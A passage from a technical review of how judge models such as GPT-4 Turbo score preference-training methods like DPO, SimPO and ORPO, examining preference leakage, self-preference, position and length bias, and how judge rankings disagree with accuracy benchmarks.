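Because GPT-4 labelled the pairs in UltraFeedback, the GPT-4 Turbo judge in AlpacaEval 2 may favour methods that fit those labels more closely.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured how much a judge favours models trained on data from the judge itself or a related model. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote answers to the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers and had the three large models judge the resulting "students" against one another. For students $i$ and $j$, the leakage score is

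$$PLS(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{WR(i,i) - AVG(i,j)}{AVG(i,j)} + \frac{WR(j,j) - AVG(j,i)}{AVG(j,i)}\right)$$

where $WR(i,j)$ is student $i$'s win rate when student $j$'s teacher is the judge, and $AVG(i,j)$ is the average of $WR(i,i)$ and $WR(i,j)$. Suppose the GPT-4o student wins 60 per cent of comparisons with the Gemini student when GPT-4o judges, and 40 per cent when Gemini judges. The average is 50, and the leakage score is 20 per cent. For evenly matched students, the score is simply the number of points by which the win rate changes with the judge.

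Averaged over Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, the score was 23.6 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4 per cent for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1 per cent for GPT-4o and Llama. A shared origin therefore does not always produce a bias.

Those students had learned from text their teachers wrote. In DPO, a labeller may do no more than choose between two answers, which passes on much less of its style. Li and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Mistral 7B on human-written answers and then applying DPO. GPT-4o labelled the pairs for one student, and Gemini labelled them for the other. The leakage score fell to 7.7 per cent on Arena-Hard and 2.7 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.

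GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo are also related models, not the same one. In the experiment with teacher-written answers, using models closely related to the teachers as judges, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o, reduced the average score from 23.6 to 8.9 per cent, and using older related models reduced it to 2.8 per cent. Li and colleagues did not try related judges with DPO. If the score fell in the same proportion there, about 2 per cent would remain, but this is only a rough guess.

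The judges did not seem to recognize their students' answers: when asked to identify them, they did about as well as chance. But a small classifier could tell the three students' answers apart 82.4 per cent of the time, so the answers did carry traces of the teachers. Rewriting the answers to neutralize their style cut the leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent. At least part of the leakage is therefore a style bias that comes from the training data.

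Work from 2026 on self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, has mixed results. A judge that rates its own answers highly may just write good answers, so several of these studies compare its ratings with other judges' ratings of the same answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8 per cent of the bias.

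In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge one another on Arena-Hard. GPT-4o rated its own answers 38 per cent lower than the other judges did, while GLM-4-Flash rated its own 90 per cent higher.

Two studies of model families found much weaker preferences. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured smaller models from their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 per cent, while a Qwen judge marked down the model from its own family by 2.8 per cent. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant family preference for any of three models that wrote answers.

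*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) offers a possible reason for the differences, which is that judges may favor familiar wording. Ten models judged sets of story constraints that models had selected from a shared pool, so the judges had no prose style to prefer. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know which model had made the selections, which fits the rewriting result in the leakage study. However, familiar wording may not be the whole explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers that judges found about equally predictable, and some self-preference remained even among the most predictable ones.

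If several methods train the same base model on the same GPT-4 labels, they should share most of the benefit from a related judge. This shared benefit raises their win rates over the base model, so it exaggerates what preference training achieves, but it largely cancels when the methods are compared with each other. Any extra benefit to a method that fits the labels more closely would not cancel. Li and colleagues varied the labeller but not the loss, so their results do not show how large that extra benefit is.

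The risk is greater when a survey takes scores from separate papers. If one method was trained on human labels and another on GPT-4 labels, a GPT-4 judge may favour the second for reasons unrelated to the loss.

### Position, inconsistency and the wording of the prompt

Wei, He and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks*, tested the judging procedure. They collected prompts that researchers had used to compare models, eight for Reddit summaries and ten for Anthropic's dialogues, and tried each with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge. Each combination of model and prompt judged 1,000 pairs of answers with recorded human preferences, with each pair presented in both orders.

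A judge scored a point only if, with the answers shown in both orders, it chose the one people preferred each time. A coin flip would score 25 per cent, and a judge that always chose the first answer would score zero. No combination of model and prompt reached 70 per cent, and several scored below 20 per cent. The best result on summaries was 66.7 per cent, from GPT-4o with the prompt from the first DPO paper. The best on dialogues was 61.8 per cent, from GPT-4o with a different prompt.

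Wei and colleagues found that the same model could prefer the first answer with one prompt and the second with another. GPT-4o mini also favoured different positions in two newer papers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), its verdict depended on the order for 329 pairs of summaries, and in 273 of them it chose whichever summary came second.

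Some current judges have almost no position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how often each judge chose the first answer. The rate differed from 50 per cent by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, but by 12.5 for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Researchers who choose a judge to save money are therefore more likely to get one with position bias.

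Position bias should affect all methods about equally as long as the order is random or the judge sees both orders. Suppose that in a share $k$ of comparisons the judge ignores the content and picks a position. Each model wins half of these, so a true win rate $w$ becomes

$$w' = (1-k)\,w + 50k$$

With $k = 0.2$, win rates of 60 and 55 per cent become 58 and 54. The ranking stays the same, but the smaller gap is harder to distinguish from sampling error. In line with this, Feuer and colleagues found that judging each pair in only one order made very little difference to Arena-Hard's results.

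Inconsistent verdicts have a similar effect. Even at temperature 0, which is meant to make a model's output as predictable as possible, GPT-4o repeated its verdict on an identical prompt only about 97 per cent of the time. If 3 per cent of verdicts flip at random, a 5-point gap shrinks to 4.7 points.

The wording of the judge's prompt can favour some methods over others. On the dialogues, two prompts for GPT-4o were almost equally accurate, at 61.0 and 60.3 per cent. With the first, the judge agreed with people 2.9 points more often when they had preferred the longer answer than when they had not. With the second, the difference was 25.5 points. A comparison between standard DPO and R-DPO, whose models write shorter answers, could easily come out differently under these two prompts.

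A judge prompt can favor one method even when it is used for every method, since it may reward what that method does well. In the first DPO paper, for example, adding conciseness to the criteria turned DPO's narrow loss to PPO into a narrow win. When Feuer and colleagues varied the parts of Arena-Hard one at a time, the judge's instructions and the choice of baseline mattered most.

### Rankings under different judges

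The best evidence that such biases leave rankings intact comes from the AlpacaEval paper itself. Dubois and colleagues had three different models judge five models, with GPT-4 Turbo's answers as the baseline each time. The figures are LC win rates:

| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.0 | 40.4 | 32.7 | 30.2 | 19.3 |
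| Claude 3 Opus | 50.0 | 43.3 | 28.2 | 20.5 | 16.7 |
| Mistral Large | 50.0 | 47.5 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 28.9 |

All three judges ranked the models in the same order. Claude 3 Opus ranked GPT-4 Turbo above itself, and Mistral Large ranked both of them above itself. Mistral Large scored itself 12.8 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo scored it, but it also scored the three other models that ranked below the baseline 4.1 to 9.6 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo did, so self-preference explains only part of the difference.

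The gaps between the models were much less stable than their order. Claude 3 Opus led Mistral Large by 7.7 points with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, by 15.1 with Claude and by 2.0 with Mistral. The gap between each pair of neighbours in the ranking varied by 7 to 13 points across judges. SimPO with GANPO led plain SimPO by 2.2 points on one base model and 0.7 on another. If changing the judge shifted those leads as much as it shifted the gaps in the table, either version could come out ahead.

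The change would probably be smaller for two models trained from one base, because they are much more alike. The DPO experiment by Li and colleagues is closer to this case, since its two students shared a base model and a loss and differed only in which model had labelled their preference pairs. Replacing GPT-4o with Gemini as judge changed the win rate between them by up to 2.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.7 on Arena-Hard. That is enough to reverse a win rate of 51 or 52 per cent, but not one of 60. Comparisons between methods that share a labeller should be less sensitive to the choice of judge, because in this experiment each judge had labelled the pairs for one of the two students.

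*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) found a similar limit with another kind of closely related system. It compared different ways of looking up documents before answering a question. GPT-5.1 wrote every answer, so any bias of a GPT-5.1 judge towards its own answers would apply to all the systems. The exact ranking of the systems still depended on the judging procedure, but their division into broad tiers did not.

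A survey could reasonably report a large lead based on one judge, but a lead of a point or two should be checked with others. Even then, agreement between judges rules out only the biases they don't share. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the ratings from their ten judges towards the group's consensus, which raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81 on a set of 100 prompts. They warn that if most judges have the same bias, the consensus will have it too. Style may be one such bias, since it correlated almost perfectly with the overall score for all four judges that Feuer and colleagues tested.

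## One set of methods ranked by a judge and by tests with right answers

Using a program to mark answers against a key avoids the biases that all judge models share. Two publications compared the same nine preference-training methods from the same four starting points. Meng and colleagues (2024) used judge models in the paper that introduced SimPO, while Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) used six accuracy-scored benchmarks in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. SimPO had the highest length-controlled (LC) win rate from all four starting points, but it did not have the highest accuracy from any of them.

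### The SimPO loss

Where DPO compares an answer's probability with the reference model's, SimPO uses only the average log-probability per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{SimPO} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, $\beta$ scales the scores, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the preferred answer's score has to exceed the other's.

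Dividing by length matters because each additional token lowers an answer's total log-probability. Suppose the preferred answer has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.8, and the other has 100 tokens with an average of −1.2. The preferred answer has the higher average but the lower total (−160 against −120), so a loss based on totals would have to inflate the probability of long answers to rank it first.

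One of the Llama models uses $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, which gives scores of −1.6 and −2.4. The lead of 0.8 is 0.2 short of the margin, so $\sigma(-0.2)$ is 0.45 and the loss is 0.80. Without the margin, the loss would be 0.37. The margin therefore raises the loss on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, so training continues to widen the lead more strongly.

Meng and colleagues also argue that the average log-probability is closer to what a model uses when it generates text, since generation doesn't involve a reference model. In almost half of the training pairs that DPO's reward ranked correctly, the preferred answer had a lower average log-probability than the other answer.

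Their tests of the separate parts suggest that the length division matters more than the margin. On Mistral-7B trained from the raw model, removing the length division cut the LC win rate from 21.5 to 11.9 per cent and lengthened the average answer from 1,868 to 2,345 characters. Removing the margin cut the win rate to 16.8. Adding the length division to DPO raised DPO's win rate from 15.1 to 21.0, so this one change may account for most of SimPO's lead in that case. But on the chat version of Mistral, the same change lowered DPO's win rate from 26.8 to 21.7. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the data, because preferred answers were noticeably longer than rejected ones in the first dataset but not in the second.

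### Four starting points and the tuning of each method

The two base models were Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. In the "Base" settings, Meng and colleagues first fine-tuned the raw model on UltraChat-200k, a public set of chat dialogues, and then applied each method to the GPT-4-labelled pairs in UltraFeedback. In the "Instruct" settings, they started from the developers' chat models. They had each model generate five answers to every UltraFeedback prompt, then used the reward model PairRM to select the best and worst as the training pair. Several of the long-winded systems on the AlpacaEval leaderboard also used PairRM.

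The comparison includes DPO, IPO, KTO, ORPO, CPO, R-DPO, SimPO and two methods from 2023, RRHF and SLiC-HF. RRHF and SLiC-HF both penalize the model when the preferred answer doesn't score higher than the other, and both add a supervised term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer. ORPO and CPO also have a supervised term.

Meng and colleagues tuned more carefully than most researchers who introduce a method. They warn that earlier work may have underrated the importance of tuning and so reported weak results for competing methods. They trained every method for one pass through the data in batches of 128, and for each they searched over four learning rates and the settings specific to its loss. If they tried every combination, they did 12 runs each for DPO, KTO and CPO, 16 each for IPO, ORPO and RRHF, 48 each for R-DPO and SimPO, and 64 for SLiC-HF. SimPO would then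 have had four times as many chances as DPO to get a good result by luck. But it also beat R-DPO, which had as many chances, and SLiC-HF, which had more.

They write that they report the best performance of each competing method, so judge scores presumably guided the choice of settings too.

### What the judges preferred

The length correction changed the ranking most for the chat version of Mistral:

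| Method | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench (GPT-4 Turbo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1,676 | 14.7 | 17.1 | 12.6 | 6.2 |
| SimPO | 2,193 | 34.8 | 32.1 | 21.0 | 6.6 |
| R-DPO | 1,784 | 24.5 | 27.3 | 16.1 | 6.2 |
| DPO | 1,808 | 24.9 | 26.8 | 16.3 | 6.3 |
| RRHF | 1,927 | 24.8 | 25.3 | 18.1 | 6.5 |
| KTO | 1,901 | 23.6 | 24.5 | 17.9 | 6.4 |
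| ORPO | 2,022 | 24.9 | 24.5 | 20.8 | 6.4 |
| SLiC-HF | 2,088 | 24.6 | 24.1 | 18.9 | 6.5 |
| CPO | 3,245 | 28.8 | 23.8 | 22.6 | 6.3 |
| IPO | 2,024 | 20.3 | 20.3 | 16.2 | 6.4 |

CPO produced by far the longest answers. It ranked second on raw win rate but eighth after the length correction. R-DPO, whose loss has a length penalty, rose from seventh to second. CPO came first on Arena-Hard, which had no length correction at the time. Its answers there were 51 per cent longer than SimPO's, and Meng and colleagues suggest that the extra length helped it.

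Rankings changed less in the other settings. On Mistral-Base, KTO rose from seventh to fifth and RRHF fell from fifth to seventh. On Llama-3-Instruct, CPO fell from fifth to seventh. SimPO ranked first on both metrics in every setting, so its top place does not depend on the raw figure.

The size of its lead does depend on that. The abstract gives leads over DPO of up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, which is an LC figure, and up to 7.5 on Arena-Hard. This is how the leads compare with the difference in length between SimPO's answers and DPO's:

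| Setting | AlpacaEval 2: length | Raw lead | LC lead | Arena-Hard: length | Arena-Hard lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | +26% | 8.3 | 6.4 | +11% | 6.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | +21% | 9.9 | 5.3 | +4% | 4.7 |
| Llama-3-Base | +13% | 4.8 | 3.8 | +25% | 7.5 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | −3% | 2.6 | 4.4 | −5% | 1.2 |

On Arena-Hard, SimPO's lead over DPO grows as its answers get longer relative to DPO's. This pattern holds across all four cases, and the headline lead of 7.5 points comes from the case with the greatest difference in length. With only four cases, the pattern could be due to chance, and SimPO still leads by 1.2 points where its answers are shorter than DPO's. Even so, 7.5 points is a poor estimate of how much better SimPO's answers are.

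Meng and colleagues say instead that SimPO exploits length very little. Their main evidence is that its LC win rate is consistently higher than its raw win rate. The table above shows that this isn't true for Mistral-Instruct, and the comparison mostly depends on whether a model's answers are shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's baseline answers. Most of the nine methods also have a higher LC win rate than raw win rate in most settings. SimPO still leads DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points after the length correction, which is better evidence for their view.

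MT-Bench barely distinguishes the methods. With Llama-3-Instruct, five of the nine score 7.0, and the starting model scores 6.9. Meng and colleagues attribute small differences in MT-Bench scores to chance.

Better training labels also narrowed some of the gaps between methods. When Meng and colleagues replaced PairRM with a stronger reward model on Llama-3-Instruct, DPO and SimPO had the same raw win rate, 47.5, and IPO scored 0.1 points higher than SimPO on Arena-Hard. SimPO's answers were 11 per cent shorter than DPO's, so the equal raw win rate still favours SimPO. DPO's LC win rate rose from 40.3 to 48.2 and SimPO's from 44.7 to 53.7, so DPO gained more from the new labels than it would have from switching to SimPO's loss.

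### A test with human voters

Meng and colleagues also trained Gemma-2-9B-it, a Google chat model, with SimPO and submitted it to Chatbot Arena, where people judge the models. The original model ranked 36th. On 16 September 2024 the SimPO version ranked 25th, ahead of every other model with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They had developed it using only automatic metrics, so the ranking tested whether people would also favor a model the judge had favored, and to a fair extent they did.

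This did not test SimPO against DPO, because they reported no human votes on the DPO version they had trained of the same model. That version had an LC win rate of 67.8 per cent, against 72.4 for SimPO, and almost the same Arena-Hard score (58.9 against 59.1). It might have climbed as far. The SimPO version's AlpacaEval answers were also 17 per cent longer than the original model's, and Arena voters tend to prefer longer answers.

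On the judge's LC win rate, this 9-billion-parameter model scored 72.4%, compared with 55.0% for the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. Arena visitors preferred it to its predecessor but still ranked it 25th.

### The same methods on six accuracy tests

Liu and colleagues list AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench among the field's benchmarks, but the experiment in their survey uses the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of tests with right answers. It has six tests: IFEval, which checks instruction following; BBH and MUSR, which test reasoning in several steps; MATH, a set of mathematics problems; GPQA, which has hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry; and MMLU-Pro, a more difficult successor to MMLU. They write that their setup follows Meng and colleagues', and they describe the same four starting points and datasets.

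The table puts the LC win rates beside the average over the six tests:

| Method | Mistral-Base: LC | Accuracy | Mistral-Instruct: LC | Accuracy | Llama-3-Base: LC | Accuracy | Llama-3-Instruct: LC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4 | 25.4 | 17.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 | 31.9 | 26.0 | 38.6 |
| RRHF | 11.6 | 25.2 | 25.3 | 33.3 | 10.8 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 38.7 |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9 | 27.5 | 24.1 | 33.6 | 12.1 | 35.1 | 26.9 | 37.4 |
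| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 26.8 | 34.2 | 18.2 | 33.9 | 40.3 | 38.2 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 26.5 | 20.3 | 34.0 | 14.4 | 34.4 | 35.6 | 38.2 |
| CPO | 9.8 | 26.4 | 23.8 | 33.1 | 12.3 | 32.9 | 28.9 | 38.6 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 28.6 | 24.5 | 34.0 | 14.2 | 34.8 | 33.1 | 37.3 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 31.6 | 24.5 | 32.6 | 12.2 | 34.5 | 28.5 | 37.3 |
| R-DPO | 17.4 | 26.0 | 27.3 | 34.2 | 17.6 | 34.4 | 41.1 | 38.5 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 26.4 | 32.1 | 33.7 | 22.0 | 34.7 | 44.7 | 37.8 |

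The judge's ranking and the accuracy ranking differ most on the starting models. The judge rates each starting model below all nine models trained from it. On accuracy, the Mistral chat model scores 34.9, and every method lowers that score. On Llama-3-Instruct, only RRHF raises accuracy, by 0.1 points. CPO leaves it unchanged, and the other seven methods lower it.

Liu and colleagues write that ORPO "consistently achieves the highest average scores" on the two Base models and outperforms the other methods on IFEval, BBH and MATH. Their table supports this only for Mistral. On Llama-3-Base, ORPO's average of 34.5 is the fourth highest, behind SLiC-HF (35.1), KTO (34.8) and SimPO (34.7), and SLiC-HF also beats it on all three tests.

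They also interpret ORPO's averages as a sign that it effectively aligns models with human preferences, although none of the six tests measures a human preference.

### Did both comparisons use the same trained models?

Meng and colleagues published nearly all of their trained models, so Liu and colleagues could have tested those instead of doing dozens of training runs themselves. The survey describes the training steps but does not specify who carried them out. If Liu and colleagues retrained the models, the rankings could disagree because the two sets of training runs differed, as well as because of the tests.

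The results for Mistral-Base suggest that the survey reused Meng and colleagues' trained models. In Meng and colleagues' own tests, their RRHF model scored 4.8 per cent on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and the next lowest method scored 18.1. In the survey, RRHF scored 1.7 per cent on MATH and the next lowest method scored 7.1. The nine methods rank in nearly the same order on both tests, with a Spearman correlation of 0.97. Two independent sets of training runs would be unlikely to both give RRHF such an unusually low score. On Llama-3-Base, however, the two orders hardly match, so the case for reuse there is much weaker.

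ORPO's model for Mistral-Base is the exception, because it came from neither team. Meng and colleagues write that they started ORPO from the same fine-tuned model as the other methods, but they published ORPO models for three settings and none for Mistral-Base. Their figures for it, an LC win rate of 14.7 per cent and a raw win rate of 12.2, exactly match those of a model released by KAIST AI, the Korean research group that developed ORPO. KAIST AI gives 14.7 as that model's official LC win rate, and its *Mistral-ORPO-β (7B)* gives the raw rate as 12.20.

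KAIST AI trained that model directly from the base Mistral model, without supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, using 61,000 pairs from a cleaned version of UltraFeedback. The row labelled ORPO therefore differs from the others in its starting point and data as well as its loss. It is unclear whether Liu and colleagues used the same model, but if they did, that would help explain the most conspicuous number in their table.

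### ORPO's lead and IFEval

On Mistral-Base, ORPO has the highest average on the survey's tests, at 31.6. KTO is second at 28.6, while DPO averages 26.8 and SimPO 26.4. Most of that lead comes from IFEval, where ORPO scores 28.4 and the other eight methods score between 8.0 and 12.9.

Each test contributes a sixth of the average, so ORPO's 15.5-point lead over KTO on IFEval accounts for 2.6 points of its 2.9-point overall lead. Without IFEval, ORPO still ranks first, but its lead over KTO falls to 0.4 points (32.2 to 31.8). It keeps about half of its lead over DPO (2.2 of 4.8 points) because it also did much better than DPO on MATH.

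ORPO has no clear advantage on IFEval in the other settings. Its score of 40.0 on Llama-3-Base is close to those of KTO, SimPO and SLiC-HF, and its score on the Mistral chat model is the lowest of the nine. If the loss itself gave ORPO an advantage, it should have appeared at least on Llama-3-Base. ORPO's high score on Mistral-Base is more likely due to the use of a separately trained model with different data.

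The low scores of the other methods also look suspicious. The starting model for Mistral-Base scores 3.4 per cent on IFEval, while the Llama model with the same supervised training scores 29.0. Chat models expect each turn in a particular format, and a competent model can fail a test that uses another. Meng and colleagues mention such a mismatch as one possible reason for their weak mathematics scores. KAIST AI reports that its ORPO model followed all the instructions in 52.9 per cent of IFEval's prompts, far above the survey's 28.4. The checks may have been combined differently in the two figures, but a gap this size suggests that the way the test is run strongly affects the scores.

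### How well the two rankings agree

To calculate Spearman's correlation for Mistral-Base, we rank the nine methods on both measures, with tied methods sharing the average of their places:

| Method | Rank by LC win rate | Rank by accuracy | Difference, $d$ | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 1 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 30.25 |
| R-DPO | 2 | 8 | 6 | 36 |
| DPO | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| ORPO | 4 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
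| KTO | 5 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| IPO | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| RRHF | 7 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| SLiC-HF | 8 | 3 | 5 | 25 |
| CPO | 9 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |

The squares add up to 121.5, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 121.5}{9 \times (81-1)} = 1 - \frac{729}{720} = -0.01$$

The formula is exact only when there are no ties. Allowing for the tie between SimPO and CPO gives a rank correlation of −0.02, so knowing how the judge ranks these methods would not help in guessing their ranking on accuracy. Leaving out ORPO, because of its different origin, gives −0.08.

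The correlations for the other settings are 0.37 on Mistral-Instruct, 0.09 on Llama-3-Base and 0.20 on Llama-3-Instruct. With nine methods, chance is an unlikely explanation only for correlations of about 0.7 or stronger in either direction, so none of the four correlations differs reliably from zero.

The correlation for Llama-3-Base depends on which of two tables by Meng and colleagues is right. Their main and detailed tables list the same three pairs of LC and raw win rates for RRHF, SLiC-HF and CPO, but match them to different methods. The calculation here uses the detailed table, which is more plausible. In one pair, the raw win rate is higher than the LC win rate (13.7 against 12.3), which happens to models that write very long answers. The detailed table assigns this pair to CPO, whose answers averaged 2,495 characters, while the main table assigns it to SLiC-HF, whose answers averaged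 1,540. Using the main table's labels would give a correlation of 0.31.

A correlation near zero can also mean that one of the rankings is mostly noise, and here the accuracy ranking is the less reliable one. The nine methods span only 1.6 points of accuracy on Mistral-Instruct and 1.4 on Llama-3-Instruct, compared with 11.8 and 17.8 points of LC win rate. GPQA has four options per question, so guessing scores 25 per cent, and all the scores lie between 26 and 33. A different method ranks first on accuracy in every setting, and RRHF is last on both Base models but first on Llama-3-Instruct. On LC win rate, SimPO is always first and DPO and R-DPO always take the next two places, so the judge is responding to some stable property of these methods.

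### Mathematics and the supervised term

The accuracy tests that Meng and colleagues ran themselves remove the doubt about which models were involved. These came from an older version of the Open LLM Leaderboard: MMLU, ARC (school science questions), HellaSwag and Winograd (common sense), TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions) and GSM8K. The table gives the rank correlations with both sets of tests:

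| Setting | LC and the survey's six tests | LC and Meng and colleagues' six tests | The same without GSM8K | The two sets of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | −0.02 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3-Base | 0.09 | −0.78 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 0.20 | −0.88 | 0.55 | 0.07 |

For the two Llama models, the judge's ranking is close to the reverse of the ranking on these tests. GSM8K alone produces the reversal, and without it the correlation is moderately positive in all four settings. But dropping a test after seeing the results is not a fair way to establish agreement, and the remaining correlation depends heavily on TruthfulQA, on which preference training usually raises scores. The last column shows that, on the Llama models, the rankings from two respectable collections of accuracy tests match each other no better than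 the ranking from the survey's tests matches the judge's, so accuracy is not a single scale that could settle which method is best.

On both Llama models, the four methods with a supervised term (RRHF, SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO) take the top four places on GSM8K and the bottom four on LC win rate. On Llama-3-Instruct, they score between 64.6 and 67.4 on GSM8K, close to the starting model's 68.7, while DPO falls to 49.8 and R-DPO to 43.9. The supervised term helps on GSM8K because it keeps raising the probability of whole good answers, including their arithmetic. A loss that only widens the gap between two answers can fall even as both become less probable. This is especially harmful in mathematics, where changing a single token can make a right solution wrong.

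Meng and colleagues tested the supervised term directly by adding it to SimPO, using Llama-3-Instruct and the better labels. This one change to the loss raised the GSM8K score from 55.7 to 64.1 and lowered the LC win rate from 53.7 to 41.4, much like the pattern in the comparison of methods. The result is stronger evidence that the disagreement is more than noise than any of the correlations are.

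Part of the damage comes from tuning, however. After users complained that the published Llama model had become worse at mathematics and general knowledge, Meng and colleagues trained it again with smaller learning rates, which means smaller steps in training:

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | LC win rate | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| SimPO, learning rate 0.0000004 | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
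| SimPO, learning rate 0.0000005 | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| SimPO, learning rate 0.000001 (published) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

The GSM8K scores are higher here than in the earlier comparison because the test was set up differently. At the middle learning rate, the model gains 18.6 points of LC win rate and loses 1.5 on GSM8K. Doubling the rate adds another 9.1 points of win rate but takes almost 20 off the GSM8K score. A researcher who tunes only for win rate will pick the last row. On Gemma 2, the learning rate made little difference, and SimPO added 21 points of LC win rate while leaving both skills almost intact. The size of the drop therefore depends on the base model too, and a ranking of loss functions by GSM8K score partly reflects how aggressively each researcher trained.

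### Which kind of test suits preference training

The two tables may mean that the judge rewards something other than competence. The middle rows of the learning-rate table support this. The model's win rate rises enormously while its mathematics and knowledge scores stay where they were, so the gain must come from how the model writes or from abilities that neither test covers. The published model is worse in both subjects but has the highest win rate. Feuer and colleagues found a similar reversal with other tests, and their experiment with altered answers showed that a serious error can have little effect on a judge's rating.

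The opposite reading is that accuracy tests don't measure what preference training is meant to improve. UltraFeedback teaches a model which of several answers is more helpful, and a multiple-choice physics question doesn't test helpfulness. Meng and colleagues give the example of a question from AlpacaEval about how to tell whether someone is interested in a conversation or just being polite. The DPO model wrote a long list of signs. SimPO's answer grouped them under headings such as engagement and follow-up, with details under each, and Meng and colleagues found it easier to read. They chose the example themselves, but many users would probably agree with them, and no test in either collection could measure the difference. On this view, preference training only has to preserve the starting model's accuracy, not improve it, and most methods on the Instruct models come within two points of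 that accuracy in the survey.

IFEval offers a partial check on the second reading, because users want models to follow instructions and a program can verify whether they do. In every setting, the LC ranking agrees better with IFEval (correlations of 0.51, 0.65, 0.17 and 0.38, in the order of the tables) than with the six-test average. On both Base models, all nine methods also raised the IFEval score above the starting model's. But on the two chat models, SimPO raised the LC win rate by 15 and 19 points while lowering the IFEval score from 48.4 to 45.4 and from 50.7 to 48.8. If the judge had been rewarding helpfulness in general, instruction following would probably have improved too.

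Neither reading fits all the results. Judges seem to reward something of value, since real users voting in the Arena preferred the trained Gemma 2 model. The Llama 3 results suggest that accuracy tests matter too, because someone who asks a chatbot for help with a sum wants the right answer, and the published SimPO model gave it much less often than the model it started from.

On these figures, SimPO at a moderate learning rate is a reasonable choice for a general chat assistant, if the developer checks the model's mathematics and knowledge before release. For a model that has to stay good at arithmetic through heavier training, a loss with a supervised term looks safer, although the judge would rate the model somewhat lower. The survey's general preference for ORPO is less well supported, because the evidence comes from one base model, mostly from one test, and probably from a model that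 the competing methods had no fair chance to match.

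## A 2026 survey that recommends a method largely on judge scores

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a January 2026 preprint by independent researchers Tarun Raheja and Nilay Pochhi, includes a decision guide for practitioners that recommends SimPO as the default method. Most of the evidence for SimPO's performance is a results table in which judge models produced the scores in three of the five columns. Almost none of the table's Llama 3 scores for SimPO match those in the SimPO paper.

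### Three axes

Raheja and Pochhi sort methods by three design choices. The first is the preference model, which turns rewards into preference probabilities. Most methods use Bradley-Terry, while KTO is based on prospect theory, a psychological theory of how people weigh gains and losses. The second is regularization, which keeps the trained model close to its starting point. PPO has an explicit KL penalty and DPO an implicit one, while SimPO and ORPO have no reference model. The third is the data, which is fixed for offline methods such as DPO and SimPO but generated during training for online methods such as PPO.

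The survey argues that known failures follow from particular combinations of these choices. For example, an offline method learns nothing about a good answer if no training pair resembles it. The survey cites a theorem that offline methods such as DPO and IPO need data covering everything a model might write, while online methods only need data covering what the best model would write.

### The results table

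Raheja and Pochhi give these results for Llama-3-8B, sorted here by LC win rate:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 (LC) | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | GSM8K | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 31.5 | 34.1 | 7.9 | 73.9 | 1.2× |
| PPO | 28.4 | 31.2 | 7.8 | 74.3 | 4–8× |
| ORPO | 26.3 | 28.5 | 7.6 | 73.1 | 1.0× |
| DPO | 25.1 | 27.8 | 7.6 | 73.2 | 1.5× |
| IPO | 24.8 | 26.9 | 7.5 | 73.0 | 1.5× |
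| KTO | 23.6 | 25.4 | 7.4 | 72.8 | 1.3× |
| Starting model | 15.2 | 18.3 | 7.1 | 72.1 | 1× |

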